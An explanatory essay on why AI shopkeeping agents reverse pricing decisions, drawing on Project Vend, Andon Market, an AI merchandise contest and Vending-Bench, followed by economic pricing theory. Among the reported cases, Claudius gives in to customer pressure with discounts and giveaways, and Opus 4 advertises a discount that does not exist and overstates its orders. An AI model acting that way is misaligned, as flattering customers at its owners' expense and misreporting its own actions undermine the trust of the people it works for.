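# Why AI agents keep reversing their decisions when they do not know costs or demand

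## What thrashing is, and the pricing ideas needed to judge it

In 2025 an AI shopkeeper in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced that it would stop offering discount codes. It was offering them again within days, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

The shopkeeper was an LLM agent, a large language model that acts through tools, such as setting a price or sending an order, over many steps. Companies and researchers now give such agents small shops to run, some real and some simulated. The agents decide what to stock, how much to order and what to charge, and sometimes they undo those decisions for no apparent reason. They cut a price and then raise it back, or follow a small order with a large one while customers keep buying at the same rate. People disagree about why this happens, and the disagreement is hard to follow without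 a way to tell a bad reversal from a good one.

An *unwarranted reversal* means undoing a decision when nothing learned since would change the choice of a seller with a sound statistical model. This imaginary seller has the same records as the agent and draws the right conclusions from them, so a reversal that happens to make money can still be unwarranted. *Thrashing* means repeated unwarranted reversals of the same decision. The return of the discount codes was at most one unwarranted reversal, which is not enough to count as thrashing.

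A seller can have good reasons to change a price and then change it back. It may be running a planned test, charging more for a week to see what happens. It may be responding to real news, such as a temporary rise in the wholesale price. Or it may be acting strategically against a rival, matching a price cut and raising the price again when the rival gives up. Thrashing can produce the same price record, so a judge also needs to know what the agent knew at each change and, for a test, whether it had set out the plan beforehand. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is weak evidence, because the model can write a plausible one for almost any price.

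### How an agent carries a decision from one day to the next

Unlike a human shopkeeper, an LLM agent does not carry memories from one decision to the next. A program sends the model text (instructions, recent events, perhaps some notes), carries out the action it chooses, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Each call is a fresh decision, so if the agent gives up discounts on Monday, that choice affects Thursday's decision only if some trace of it is in the text.

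A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory". The larger Claude models of mid-2026 can hold up to a million tokens, or word fragments. However, accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, and a shop that runs for months can produce more text than even a large window holds.

Agents therefore write notes to themselves. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulated vending-machine business, gave the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history at each step. For anything older, the agent had to consult a scratchpad or one of two databases. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote a long summary of every simulated day, including the items sold, the remaining stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved any of these summaries. A decision to keep a price steady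 would have been lost in the same way. Forgetting cannot be the whole problem, though, because Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the agents' breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up.

Newer systems handle this more carefully. The instructions for Anthropic's *Memory tool* tell the model to check its notes first, and warn that it may lose anything it has not recorded when the context window resets. Long tasks still require choosing what to keep. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* notes that the usual remedies, summarising and trimming, make this choice irreversible, even though it is hard to know what later steps will need. Anthropic's solution was to store a complete log outside the window for the agent to search. In May, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announced "dreaming", an Anthropic feature that reviews past sessions on a schedule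 and tidies the agent's notes between sessions.

Even if a note survives, the agent may not follow it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, written for users of its programming agent, explains that the model treats saved instructions and notes as context and that nothing forces it to follow them. If two rules contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily. A shop's notes could easily contain both an old rule allowing a discount and a newer one ending it.

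### The snack machine

Whether a price change makes sense depends on what the seller earns at each price. For example, an imaginary snack machine sells one kind of snack. The *unit cost*, what one item costs the seller, is $1. The *margin* is the price minus the unit cost, so at a price of $3 the margin is $2.

The demand curve shows how many customers buy at each price. For this machine it is a straight line, with average daily sales equal to 20 minus 4 times the price. Each $1 increase loses four sales a day, and at $5 nobody buys.

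Daily profit is the margin times the number sold, or (p − 1)(20 − 4p) for a price p. It is zero at $1, where the machine sells 16 snacks at cost, and at $5, where it sells none. Profit plotted against price is a parabola, which is symmetrical, so it peaks halfway between these two prices. The best price is therefore the average of the unit cost and the price at which demand reaches zero, which is (1 + 5)/2 = $3. At that price the machine sells 8 snacks and earns $16 a day.

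| Price | Margin | Sales per day | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.00 | 12 | $12 |
| $2.50 | $1.50 | 10 | $15 |
| $3.00 | $2.00 | 8 | $16 |
| $3.50 | $2.50 | 6 | $15 |
| $4.00 | $3.00 | 4 | $12 |

The profit curve is flat near the top. Prices of $2.50 and $3.50 each earn $15 a day, only a dollar less than the maximum. Daily profit at price p is 16 − 4(p − 3)², so the loss grows with the square of the error. A price ten cents too high or too low reduces profit by only four cents a day, but a 25% discount code that every customer used would lower the price from $3 to $2.25, cut the margin by more than a third and reduce profit to $13.75.

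Because of this flatness, small price swings lose little profit, at least in a machine whose customers do not come to expect discounts or resent the changes. The flatness also makes these swings easy to fall into. *The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes the same problem in a simulated robot that has two equally good routes round an obstacle. If the robot replans its route at every tick and has no rule for sticking to a plan, a rounding error is enough to tip the choice, and its first step alternates between right and up while nothing in its surroundings changes. The robot is an illustration, not evidence about language models, but an agent that reconsiders its price every morning is in a similar position. Prices of $2.90 and $3.10 earn the same profit, so the agent has no profit-based reason to keep yesterday's price.

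The machine also shows how far the price should move when costs change. If the wholesaler raises the unit cost from $1 to $1.40, the best price rises by half as much, to $3.20, and it should come back down when the increase ends. But sales vary from day to day even when costs and demand stay the same. The demand curve describes an average, and if customers arrive independently, a machine that averages 8 sales a day will sell 5 or fewer on about one day in five. An agent that abandons $3 because of one such day has made an unwarranted reversal.

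The calculation changes when there is a rival in the building. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through two sellers whose sales each follow a − bp + er, where p is the seller's own price, r is the rival's, and e is the number of sales gained when the rival charges a dollar more. If c is the unit cost and each seller sets its most profitable price given the other's, both charge (a + bc)/(2b − e). Without a rival, e is zero, and the snack machine's numbers give 24/8, or $3 again. In Rawat's own example (a = 10, b = 2, e = 1, c = 1), both sellers charge 4. If one of them drops to 2, the other's best reply is 3.5, and it should return to 4 as soon as the first does, so a seller can have a good reason to reverse a price change.

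A real shopkeeper can only estimate the demand curve, using a *demand model* that estimates how many units will sell at each price and how uncertain those estimates are. A *world model* is broader. It is an agent's representation, internal or external, of how its actions change its surroundings. For a shop, this mainly covers costs, demand and delivery delays. As Rawat notes, economists use "model" for an account of preferences, beliefs and constraints, while researchers in reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward) use it for the rule that gives the next state of the world and the reward. A shopkeeping agent's world model is closer to the second sense. Neither sense refers to the language model that drives the agent.

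### Measuring instability

The simplest measure of thrashing is the share of decisions to set or confirm a price in which the agent reverses its previous choice. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a similar measure for four small open-weight models that played ten-round games in pairs, with two possible actions in each round. On average, the players changed their action in 63.8% of rounds. When they could first exchange a non-binding sentence, the average was 18.9%.

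A player who chooses at random each round, taking one action with probability p, will switch with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. A switching rate above 50% therefore suggests systematic alternation. Among the players run by one model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 91.5% switched at every opportunity when they could not exchange messages. Lorè and colleagues acknowledge that some switching is a reasonable response to a partner's move, but that explains little of the behavior here. In the two games for which they give a breakdown, most of the pairs that alternated throughout did so in step, which could not happen if each player were copying the other's last move, and sticking to one action would have scored at least as well. Results from such small models cannot show how often a frontier model running a shop would behave this way. The same measure can still be applied to prices, but because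 prices have more than two values, it should distinguish changes from reversals. A move from $3 to $3.10 to $3.20 should count as two changes and no reversal.

A second measure is the time between changes. It needs a long record because a short one cuts off the longest spells, so Lorè and colleagues preferred a rate. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) provides a human baseline. Each member of a group submits a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden, fixed target. Players hear only whether the total was too high or too low and, in some games, by how much. In the larger groups, people increasingly kept their numbers the same as the total approached the target, while LLM players went on changing theirs. In games where players heard the size of the error, 19% of people in the largest groups kept one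 number throughout, and no LLM player did. Human groups corrected about 77% of the error at a time, while LLM groups corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot. The models tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, are well behind those of late 2026.

An agent that never changes its price gets a perfect score on both measures. A snack machine that always charged $4.50 would get perfect scores while earning $7 a day.

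The third measure is variation across repeated runs with identical inputs. If an agent is given the same sales records ten times and asked for a price each time, new information cannot explain any differences in its answers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated tests because an agent may respond differently to the same task, and for more of them where results vary or mistakes are costly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. It is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 for one that succeeds four times in five, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. They also compare the kinds and order of actions the agent takes across runs, and how much its costs and running time vary. Across 15 models,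 they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

Results can vary widely between runs of the same simulated shop. In Vending-Bench, five runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the same starting point ended with an average net worth of $2,218, but the worst ended with $476, less than the $500 it began with. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the headline score in the current version of the test is an average over five runs, which hides such differences. Variation between runs is also different from thrashing within a run. An agent that switched its price between $2.50 and $3.50 on the same days in every run would be thrashing, even though its prices would be the same across runs.

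None of these counts alone shows that a reversal was unwarranted. To show that, someone has to compare the agent with the seller who has the sound statistical model. In a simulation, the designers can run that seller on the records the agent saw and count the reversals that only the agent makes. In a real shop, they would have to estimate demand first, and the comparison would be only as reliable as that estimate.

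Four explanations of the reversals compete:

- The agent has no model of cost and demand, so it has no estimate of the right price to set against the latest complaint or the latest sale.
- The agent misreads noise and delay, much as people do, taking a random dip in sales for a change in demand or ordering again because the last delivery has yet to arrive.
- Nothing holds the agent to its decisions, since every call reopens the question and an earlier choice is just one more line of text.
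- Much of the changing is sensible, because a seller who does not know demand has to try different prices, and because costs, customers and rivals really do change.

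## What AI shopkeepers have done

Most of the public record of AI agents running shops comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents. It ran Project Vend with Anthropic in 2025, opened a boutique called Andon Market in 2026 and built the Vending-Bench simulations. The main exception is a merchandise contest that AI Digest held in 2025.

### The office fridge

The discount codes date from the first phase of Project Vend, which lasted about a month. The shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Anthropic told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, email wholesalers, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs staff restocked the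 fridge and, without telling Claudius, posed as the wholesalers.

Nearly all the customers were Anthropic employees, and they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. One asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others followed, and Claudius was soon selling what it called "specialty metal items". It quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research, sometimes below what they cost. The shop's net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of cubes and then sold them at a loss. This was mispricing rather than a reversal, since Anthropic mentions no sound earlier price that Claudius abandoned.

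Claudius's reversal on discount codes is more likely to have been unwarranted. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to drop the codes, but it soon abandoned the plan.

A discount that almost every customer qualifies for is a price cut. If the margin is a fraction m of the full price, selling at 25% off earns the same profit only if sales rise by a factor of m/(m − 0.25). An item with a margin of one half must sell twice as many units, and an item with a margin of one third must sell four times as many. If the margin is a quarter or less, no increase in sales is enough. Anthropic reports no surge in sales, fall in costs or change in the customers that could have justified bringing the codes back, so restoring them probably repeated the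 mistake that ending them had corrected.

Claudius also lowered prices it had already quoted when customers cited the discounts. Each lowered quote reversed a decision, usually only because a customer had asked. Anthropic says Claudius did this for many customers but gives no count. Claudius also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

Yet the same agent left other decisions alone when it had good reason to change them. It raised a price because of high demand only once, when it moved Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95. When a customer pointed out that it was selling Coke Zero for $3.00 next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, Claudius did nothing. Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. An agent that did whatever the last customer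 wanted would have bought the Irn-Bru, so eagerness to please cannot explain everything that went wrong.

### More records, more rules and a manager

In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, in which the shop did much better and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on Sonnet 4.5, and had vending machines in San Francisco, New York and London.

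The inventory system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. Claudius also had a web browser for comparing suppliers, software for tracking customers and orders, and a tool for setting reminders. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It began quoting higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

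Anthropic also gave Claudius a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Cash set sales targets and rules, such as "No pricing under 50% margin," and had to approve every financial decision. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half.

These figures make Cash look stricter than it was. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled. A full refund gives up four times as much money as a 25% discount, so part of the apparent discipline was a switch to a more expensive kind of generosity. Anthropic suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of its CEO.

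Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among its most effective changes. This judgement is plausible and comes from people who watched the shop every day, but there is not enough evidence in the record to confirm it. The models, tools, instructions and management all changed over the same months, with no clean break between the two phases. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the agent had not changed. To isolate the effect of any one change, Anthropic would have had to run two otherwise identical shops, one with the change and one without it.

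The second phase also included a reversal that was justified by new information. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash was ready to agree to 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound until another employee mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Cash then cancelled the plan.

Neither of Anthropic's reports on Project Vend includes a log of price changes or a count of reversals. Andon Labs could have compiled one. The company says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it can check almost every customer interaction by hand, and that it uses other language models to help monitor the agents' reasoning and tool use. Since Claudius changed prices through a tool, a record of its tool calls would show when each price changed and what it had been before.

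### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna a harder job, running a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district. The company signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate card, internet access and a budget of $100,000. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs. The shop sells candles, books, prints and games.

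Reports disagree about which model Luna uses. SFist (2026) named Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the shop opened, and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* named the same model in August. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 appeared on 28 May, after the shop opened, so the shop cannot have opened with that model. Andon Labs may have switched models during the summer, in which case the shop's record combines the work of two models.

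Thirteen days into the job, Luna replied to sceptics on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs that separated the agent's decisions from those of humans. The reply, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes dozens of daily decisions about suppliers, prices, orders and staffing, but it contains no log. It mentions pricing when "COGS data conflicts with market positioning" as one of the job's difficulties. COGS is the cost of goods sold, so Luna evidently had some cost figures.

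The remark is odd in light of pricing theory. For the snack machine, one formula combines cost and demand to give a single best price. The two can conflict only if the seller uses separate rules, for example a standard markup on cost and a sense of what a boutique in that neighborhood should charge. An agent with no way to combine those rules could easily swing from one to the other. It is unknown whether Luna did, because the post includes no product names or prices.

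Luna seems to have been firmer with customers than Claudius was. In Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, a visitor tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and made little progress. But he was one customer on one day, while Claudius faced an office full of people looking for weaknesses.

Most of Luna's reported mistakes had nothing to do with price. According to The Next Web, Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it did not need on the shop floor. This was a single oversized order, not the repeated bursts of ordering that would suggest instability. Two visitors who tried to buy mugs in June exchanged emails with the shop for about two weeks, as payment links failed and instructions contradicted each other.

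The most detailed case concerns an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for further lateness. Since the employee was on time for only six shifts, the third late arrival must have come by the ninth shift. But the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to an Andon Labs post of 14 August quoted in The Star. TechFeed, summarising a report in The Decoder, says that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The Next Web reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months without going further. One of the shop's workers told Pirate Wires (2026) that his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

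Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended firing the employee, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

The episode resembles that of the Vending-Bench agent that never reread its daily summaries. Losing a note can lead an agent to change a price needlessly, but at Andon Market the lost text was a rule that called for action, so the agent changed too little.

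Andon Labs gave Luna back its rule and, at the same time, asked whether the employee was the right fit. Luna may have guessed from the question what answer its owners wanted, so the rule alone may not explain its decision. When Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with other models, the most advanced ones also chose dismissal, while weaker ones hesitated. Replays that restored the handbook but left out the question would show how much effect the rule had by itself.

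At least one smaller incident at the shop was a true reversal. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the same employee asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna approved the trip and then withdrew its approval, but the employee went anyway. Barmann does not say what prompted the change, so we cannot tell whether it was justified.

LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), which discusses a report in TIME, puts the shop's balance at $61,186 after five months. Much of the missing money may have gone into fitting out and stocking a new shop, so the accounts don't show how well the shop priced its goods.

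### The merchandise contest

In AI Village, a public project of AI Digest, several AI models work on a goal while people watch. In a 2025 contest, four agents each opened an online merchandise store and competed to make the most profit. AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected* gives the final results.

| Agent | Orders | Profit | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|
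| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $126 | $5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $68 | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | $39 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $22 | $5.50 |

The clearest reversal was about what to sell. Gemini had planned a T-shirt showing a neural network blooming like a flower. Then viewers filled the chat with invented market news, including a slump in squirrel goods and a boom in Japanese bears. Gemini immediately dropped its design and began drawing a bear in the style of a Japanese print. It kept the bear when the viewers moved on to goldfish.

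A sound statistical model would have given these messages almost no weight. The viewers were possible customers, so their enthusiasm for bears might have been weak evidence of what they would buy, but the "market" they described was an obvious fiction. Gemini probably had no good reason to reverse itself and drop the flower. It responded correctly to the same kind of message when it ignored the goldfish, so it changed course only once.

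The contest also shows why an agent's own statements cannot replace a price log. Opus 4 advertised a "mystery discount" of 38.5%, but o3 found no discount when it went through the checkout to test the offer, according to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised this timeline, which carries a warning about possible errors. A price history based on Opus 4's announcements would therefore include a price cut that never happened. Opus 4 also misread its dashboard and believed it had far more orders than it did, while Gemini was surprised to learn that it had sold anything.

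The timeline describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet as waging "discount warfare" with T-shirts at $14.99, yet that agent made the most profit per order. Larger orders or a different mix of products could explain this. Eight orders were too few for Sonnet or anyone else to tell whether its prices were right.

### A simulated year

Simulations avoid many of these problems, because every agent starts from the same position and designers can repeat the test. In Vending-Bench 2, a single agent runs a vending business for a simulated year. In a variant, Vending-Bench Arena, agents compete with each other. Vending-Bench 2 adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds, which the original version lacked. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could leave the business with about $63,000 at the end of the year. When Epoch AI wrote its description, the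 best models earned only a small fraction of that.

Andon Labs nevertheless called running vending machines "too easy" for frontier models in its launch post for Andon Market, which is quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*. Both statements can be true if models can now easily keep a machine in business but still find it hard to earn as much as possible from it.

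Newer models do not always score higher. In May, Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 did much worse on Vending-Bench than both its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and GPT 5.5. A post republished by Backlist cites the model's system card and names poor robustness against adversarial agents as one cause. An agent deceived by a dishonest supplier loses money even if it keeps its own prices steady.

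Price swings are also hard to detect from the headline score. Over a year at the snack machine, an agent that switched between $2.50 and $3.50 every day would give up $365 of profit, while one that charged a steady $4.50 would give up $3,285, nine times as much. If customers did not mind the switching, the $365 loss could easily be too small to distinguish from the differences between runs.

Orders raise the same difficulty. An agent might order the same goods twice when deliveries are late or fail, but the year-end balance is not enough to tell whether it did. Someone would have to compare each day's orders with the information the agent had then about deliveries on the way.

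### Sorting the episodes

| Episode | Type | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Discount codes restored (Claudius) | Reversal, probably unwarranted | What happened in the days between |
| Quotes lowered on request (Claudius) | Reversal, probably unwarranted | How often it happened |
| Metal cubes sold below cost (Claudius) | Mispricing | Little |
| Coke Zero kept at $3.00 (Claudius) | Failure to change | How many cans it sold |
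| Irn-Bru offer not taken up (Claudius) | Failure to change | Delivery and labor costs |
| Onion contract cancelled (Cash) | Reversal, warranted | Little |
| Attendance rule not applied (Luna) | Failure to change | Effect of the owners' hint |
| Snack trip approved, then refused (Luna) | Reversal, unclear | Why Luna changed its mind |
| Flower design dropped for a bear (Gemini) | Reversal, probably unwarranted | Whether viewers would buy bears |

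None of the accounts documents thrashing. The only price reversals were made by Claudius in its first phase, when it ran on a model from early 2025. Cases of agents changing too little are about as common, and the best-documented case is one of them.

We also can't tell from these cases how often reversals happen. If Luna made even 24 decisions a day, it made about 3,600 in five months, and the published accounts describe perhaps a dozen. Journalists and Andon Labs naturally picked the striking ones, so a routine reversal, such as moving the price of a candle up and down every week, would not have made the news.

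The discount codes could have returned for more than one reason. Claudius did not yet have its stock's purchase costs constantly displayed, so it may not have known how much each code gave away. It may have lost its note about ending the codes, or still had the note and given in to the next customer anyway. The text the model received just before it issued the first new code would narrow this down. If that text included the decision to end the codes, forgetting was not the cause, and if it also included the purchase costs, simple ignorance of costs was not the cause either.

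The agents in these accounts mostly reacted to what people told them, and misread noise and delay played little part. Anthropic attributes only one price change to demand, an increase for Sumo Citrus. Testing whether misread noise and delay cause reversals requires an agent that watches sales rise and fall without anyone talking to it.

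## The view that the agent lacks a model of cost and demand

At its best price of $3, the snack machine sells 8 snacks a day, although 20 people a day would take one if it were free. So 12 people who want a snack walk away, and some of them will complain that it costs too much. A seller with a demand model expects this and learns almost nothing from one more complaint. An agent without such a model cannot tell that complaints are normal at the right price. It may lower the price in response, notice a week later that it is earning less, and raise the price again.

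The best case for blaming the reversals on ignorance of cost and demand is that an agent with a model of both has a price to defend and can see what it would lose by giving in. An agent that knows neither the unit cost nor the demand curve can see how pleased the customer is, but not the loss. Claudius brought back its discount codes before Anthropic gave it a constant display of purchase costs, which fits this view.

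### How mistakes reach the price

Suppose the agent works out its unit cost from an invoice. One day it leaves out delivery and calculates a cost of $1, and the next day it includes delivery and calculates $2. An error in the cost shifts the price by half as much, so the best price appears to jump from $3.00 to $3.50. Whichever cost is right, the machine earns $1 less than it could on each day that the agent uses the wrong one.

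A rule of thumb can make the swing larger. Seymour Cash's ban on margins under 50% means the price must be at least twice the unit cost. If the agent reads the cost as $1, the minimum is $2, which doesn't affect its price of $3. If it reads the cost as $2, the minimum is $4, so the price rises to $4. If the true cost is $1, each day at $4 earns $4 less profit than a day at $3.

Errors about demand can do more damage. Suppose the agent charges $2.90 one week and $3.10 the next to see how customers respond. On average, it will sell 58.8 snacks in the first week and 53.2 in the second, a difference of 5.6. If customers arrive independently, weekly sales follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The difference between the two weeks then has a standard deviation of 10.6, almost twice the effect the agent is trying to measure. About 30% of the time, the estimated slope has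 the wrong sign. When that happens, customers seem to buy more as the price rises, and the formula for the best price no longer gives a sensible answer.

An estimate with the right sign can still lead to the wrong price. Suppose sales over the two weeks average exactly the expected 8 a day, and the agent estimates that each extra dollar loses b sales a day. The apparent best price is then 2 + 4/b. The true value, b = 4, gives $3. But if the machine sells 62 snacks in the first week and 50 in the second, b is 8.6 and the apparent best price is $2.47. If it sells 57 and 55, b is 1.4 and the apparent best price is $4.80. Neither result would be unusual. An agent that ran this test twice and acted on the result each time could nearly double its price even though demand had not changed.

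Testing prices that are further apart works much better. With one week at $2 and one at $4, the expected difference in sales is 56 snacks and the standard deviation is still 10.6, so the estimated slope almost never has the wrong sign. This test costs $56 in lost profit, compared with 56 cents for one week each at $2.90 and $3.10. With those closer prices, an agent would need about ten weeks at each to reduce the risk of a wrong sign to 5%.

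### How a seller can stop learning

Economists have studied this problem for half a century. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) compared a seller who does not know demand to a gambler at a slot machine with two arms. Each pull pays something and gives information about that arm alone. Similarly, a seller who charges $3 for a week learns little about what would happen at $4 without a model that connects the two prices.

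Suppose $3 is the better price but its first few weeks are unlucky. The seller moves to $4, does reasonably well and sees no reason to go back. It continues to underrate $3 because it collects no more evidence at that price. Rothschild showed that even a seller who experiments in the best possible way may never learn the true demand. This is called *incomplete learning*. The seller settles on a wrong price because it no longer learns anything useful about demand from the prices it charges.

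Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, analysed a simple version in which the seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. Customers arrive one at a time and either buy or leave. The seller updates the probability of each curve by Bayes' rule, then charges the price with the highest expected profit from the next customer. In their main example, the unit cost is zero and the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. The best prices under these curves are 0.78 and 1.33, respectively.

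At a price of 1, both curves give a 50% chance of a sale, so neither a sale nor a refusal changes the seller's beliefs about which curve is correct. This is an *uninformative price*. *Dynamic Pricing Under a General Parametric Choice Model* (Broder and Rusmevichientong, 2012) treats the more general case, in which an uninformative price is one where all the candidate demand curves cross.

The seller in the example charges exactly 1 when it thinks the second curve is two-thirds likely to be right. As its belief approaches two-thirds, its price approaches 1 and each sale gives it less information, so the belief can never pass two-thirds. According to Harrison and colleagues' formula, a seller that starts with even odds always gets stuck if the second curve is correct and gets stuck half the time if the first one is, which is three times in four overall.

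The remedy is to charge an informative test price whenever the belief gets close to the sticking point. In simulations with 2,000 customers, Harrison and colleagues found that a well-chosen test price of 0.50 limited the total loss to the profit from about four customers. When they kept the same rule for when to test but used the uninformative price as the test price, the loss rose to the profit from 144 customers.

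### Two models of the snack machine

The agent running the snack machine can fall into a similar trap. Suppose it is considering two demand models. Model A is the earlier 20 − 4p, and model B is 14 − 2p, in which customers care less about price.

| | Sales at $3 | Sales at $4 | Best price | Daily profit at best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 4 | $3 | $16 |
| Model B | 8 | 6 | $4 | $18 |

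Suppose B is correct, but the agent starts out thinking A is more likely and always acts on the likelier model. It charges $3 and expects to sell 8 snacks a day, which it does on average. At that price, any number of sales is as probable under B as under A, so the evidence never changes how likely the agent thinks each model is. The agent stays at $3 forever and gives up $2 a day.

Starting with B is safer, but one day of poor sales can still mislead the agent. If the agent starts out thinking B is 55% likely, it charges $4 and should sell 6 a day. If it sells 4 or fewer on the first day, which happens 29% of the time, A becomes the more likely model. The agent then drops its price to $3 and learns nothing more.

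This trap requires the agent to rely entirely on one model. The sellers in Harrison and colleagues' analysis weigh both models by their probabilities, and a snack machine that did so would escape the trap. If it considered the models equally likely, it would charge $3.33, where they predict different sales. It would charge at least slightly more than $3 as long as it had any doubt about A. A seller that weighs both models can be trapped only if the curves cross between the two best prices.

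### What learning costs

Most sellers do not have a short list of candidate curves. A common approach, called *certainty-equivalent pricing*, is to fit a line to past sales and charge the price that would be best if that line were exactly right. Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, explain why this can fail. The precision of the estimated slope depends on how much past prices have varied. As the price settles, new sales show more precisely how many customers buy at that price but add hardly any information about how customers would respond to a different one.

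The trouble comes from not knowing the slope of demand, which is how strongly customers react to price. *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) shows that when a seller already knows the slope and is unsure only about the overall level of demand, its choice of price does not interfere with what it learns, so it has no need to experiment.

Economists use *regret* to measure how much profit or revenue a seller loses compared with one who knew demand from the start. A seller stuck at a wrong price loses the same amount every day, so its regret grows in proportion to time. A seller who experiments well can do better, but Keskin and Zeevi proved that when demand is a straight line with unknown level and slope, no pricing policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than the square root of time. Broder and Rusmevichientong found the same rate for a wider class of demand curves.

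A rough calculation for the snack machine shows where the square root comes from. V is the squared distance between the price and $3, added up over the days of a test. Daily profit falls by four times the squared distance, so the test costs 4V dollars. Daily sales have a variance of about 8, so the variance of the estimated slope is about 8/V. Near the true slope, an error of one sale per dollar moves the apparent best price by 25 cents. After the test, the average squared error in the price is about 0.5/V, which costs 2/V dollars a day.

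Over T days the total loss is about 4V + 2T/V. This is smallest when V equals √(T/2), and the loss is then about 5.7√T dollars, which is $108 for one year and doubles to $216 for four years. The ideal V for a year is 13.5, almost exactly what the bold test provides with one week at $2 and one at $4. Smaller price changes don't reduce the profit lost for a given amount of information, because a change one tenth the size loses a hundredth as much profit per day and provides a hundredth as much information.

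What the seller knows at the start makes a great difference to how fast the loss has to grow.

| What the seller knows | Growth of regret over T days with good experiments |
|---|---|
| One of two given demand curves is correct | Stays below a fixed limit |
| Demand is a straight line, and average sales at one price are known | Proportional to log T |
| Demand is a straight line | Roughly proportional to √T |

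The middle row describes a shop that has charged the same price for years. Its records give one point on the demand line, so the seller can work out the slope from sales at any other price. If the best price is different from the old one, the seller learns about demand while charging close to the best price, and so loses little money by learning. An agent that cannot consult those records faces the harder problem in the last row, even though the shop already has the information.

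### Patience does not guarantee the truth

Even a seller that understands all this may not experiment enough to learn the demand curve, as Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) proved in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*. Their seller knows that demand is a straight line with random noise, updates its beliefs correctly and takes full account of the value of information. It prefers profit now to the same profit later, however slightly. In their pricing model, such a seller ends up with a wrong estimate of the slope with probability one, and it knows from the start that this will happen.

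Near the price that the seller currently thinks best, the cost of a small deviation and the value of the information it yields are both proportional to the square of the deviation. As the seller becomes more confident, the information becomes less valuable, until further experiments are not worth their cost. Only a seller with unlimited patience, one that cares about average profit over an endless future, can learn everything and still price optimally.

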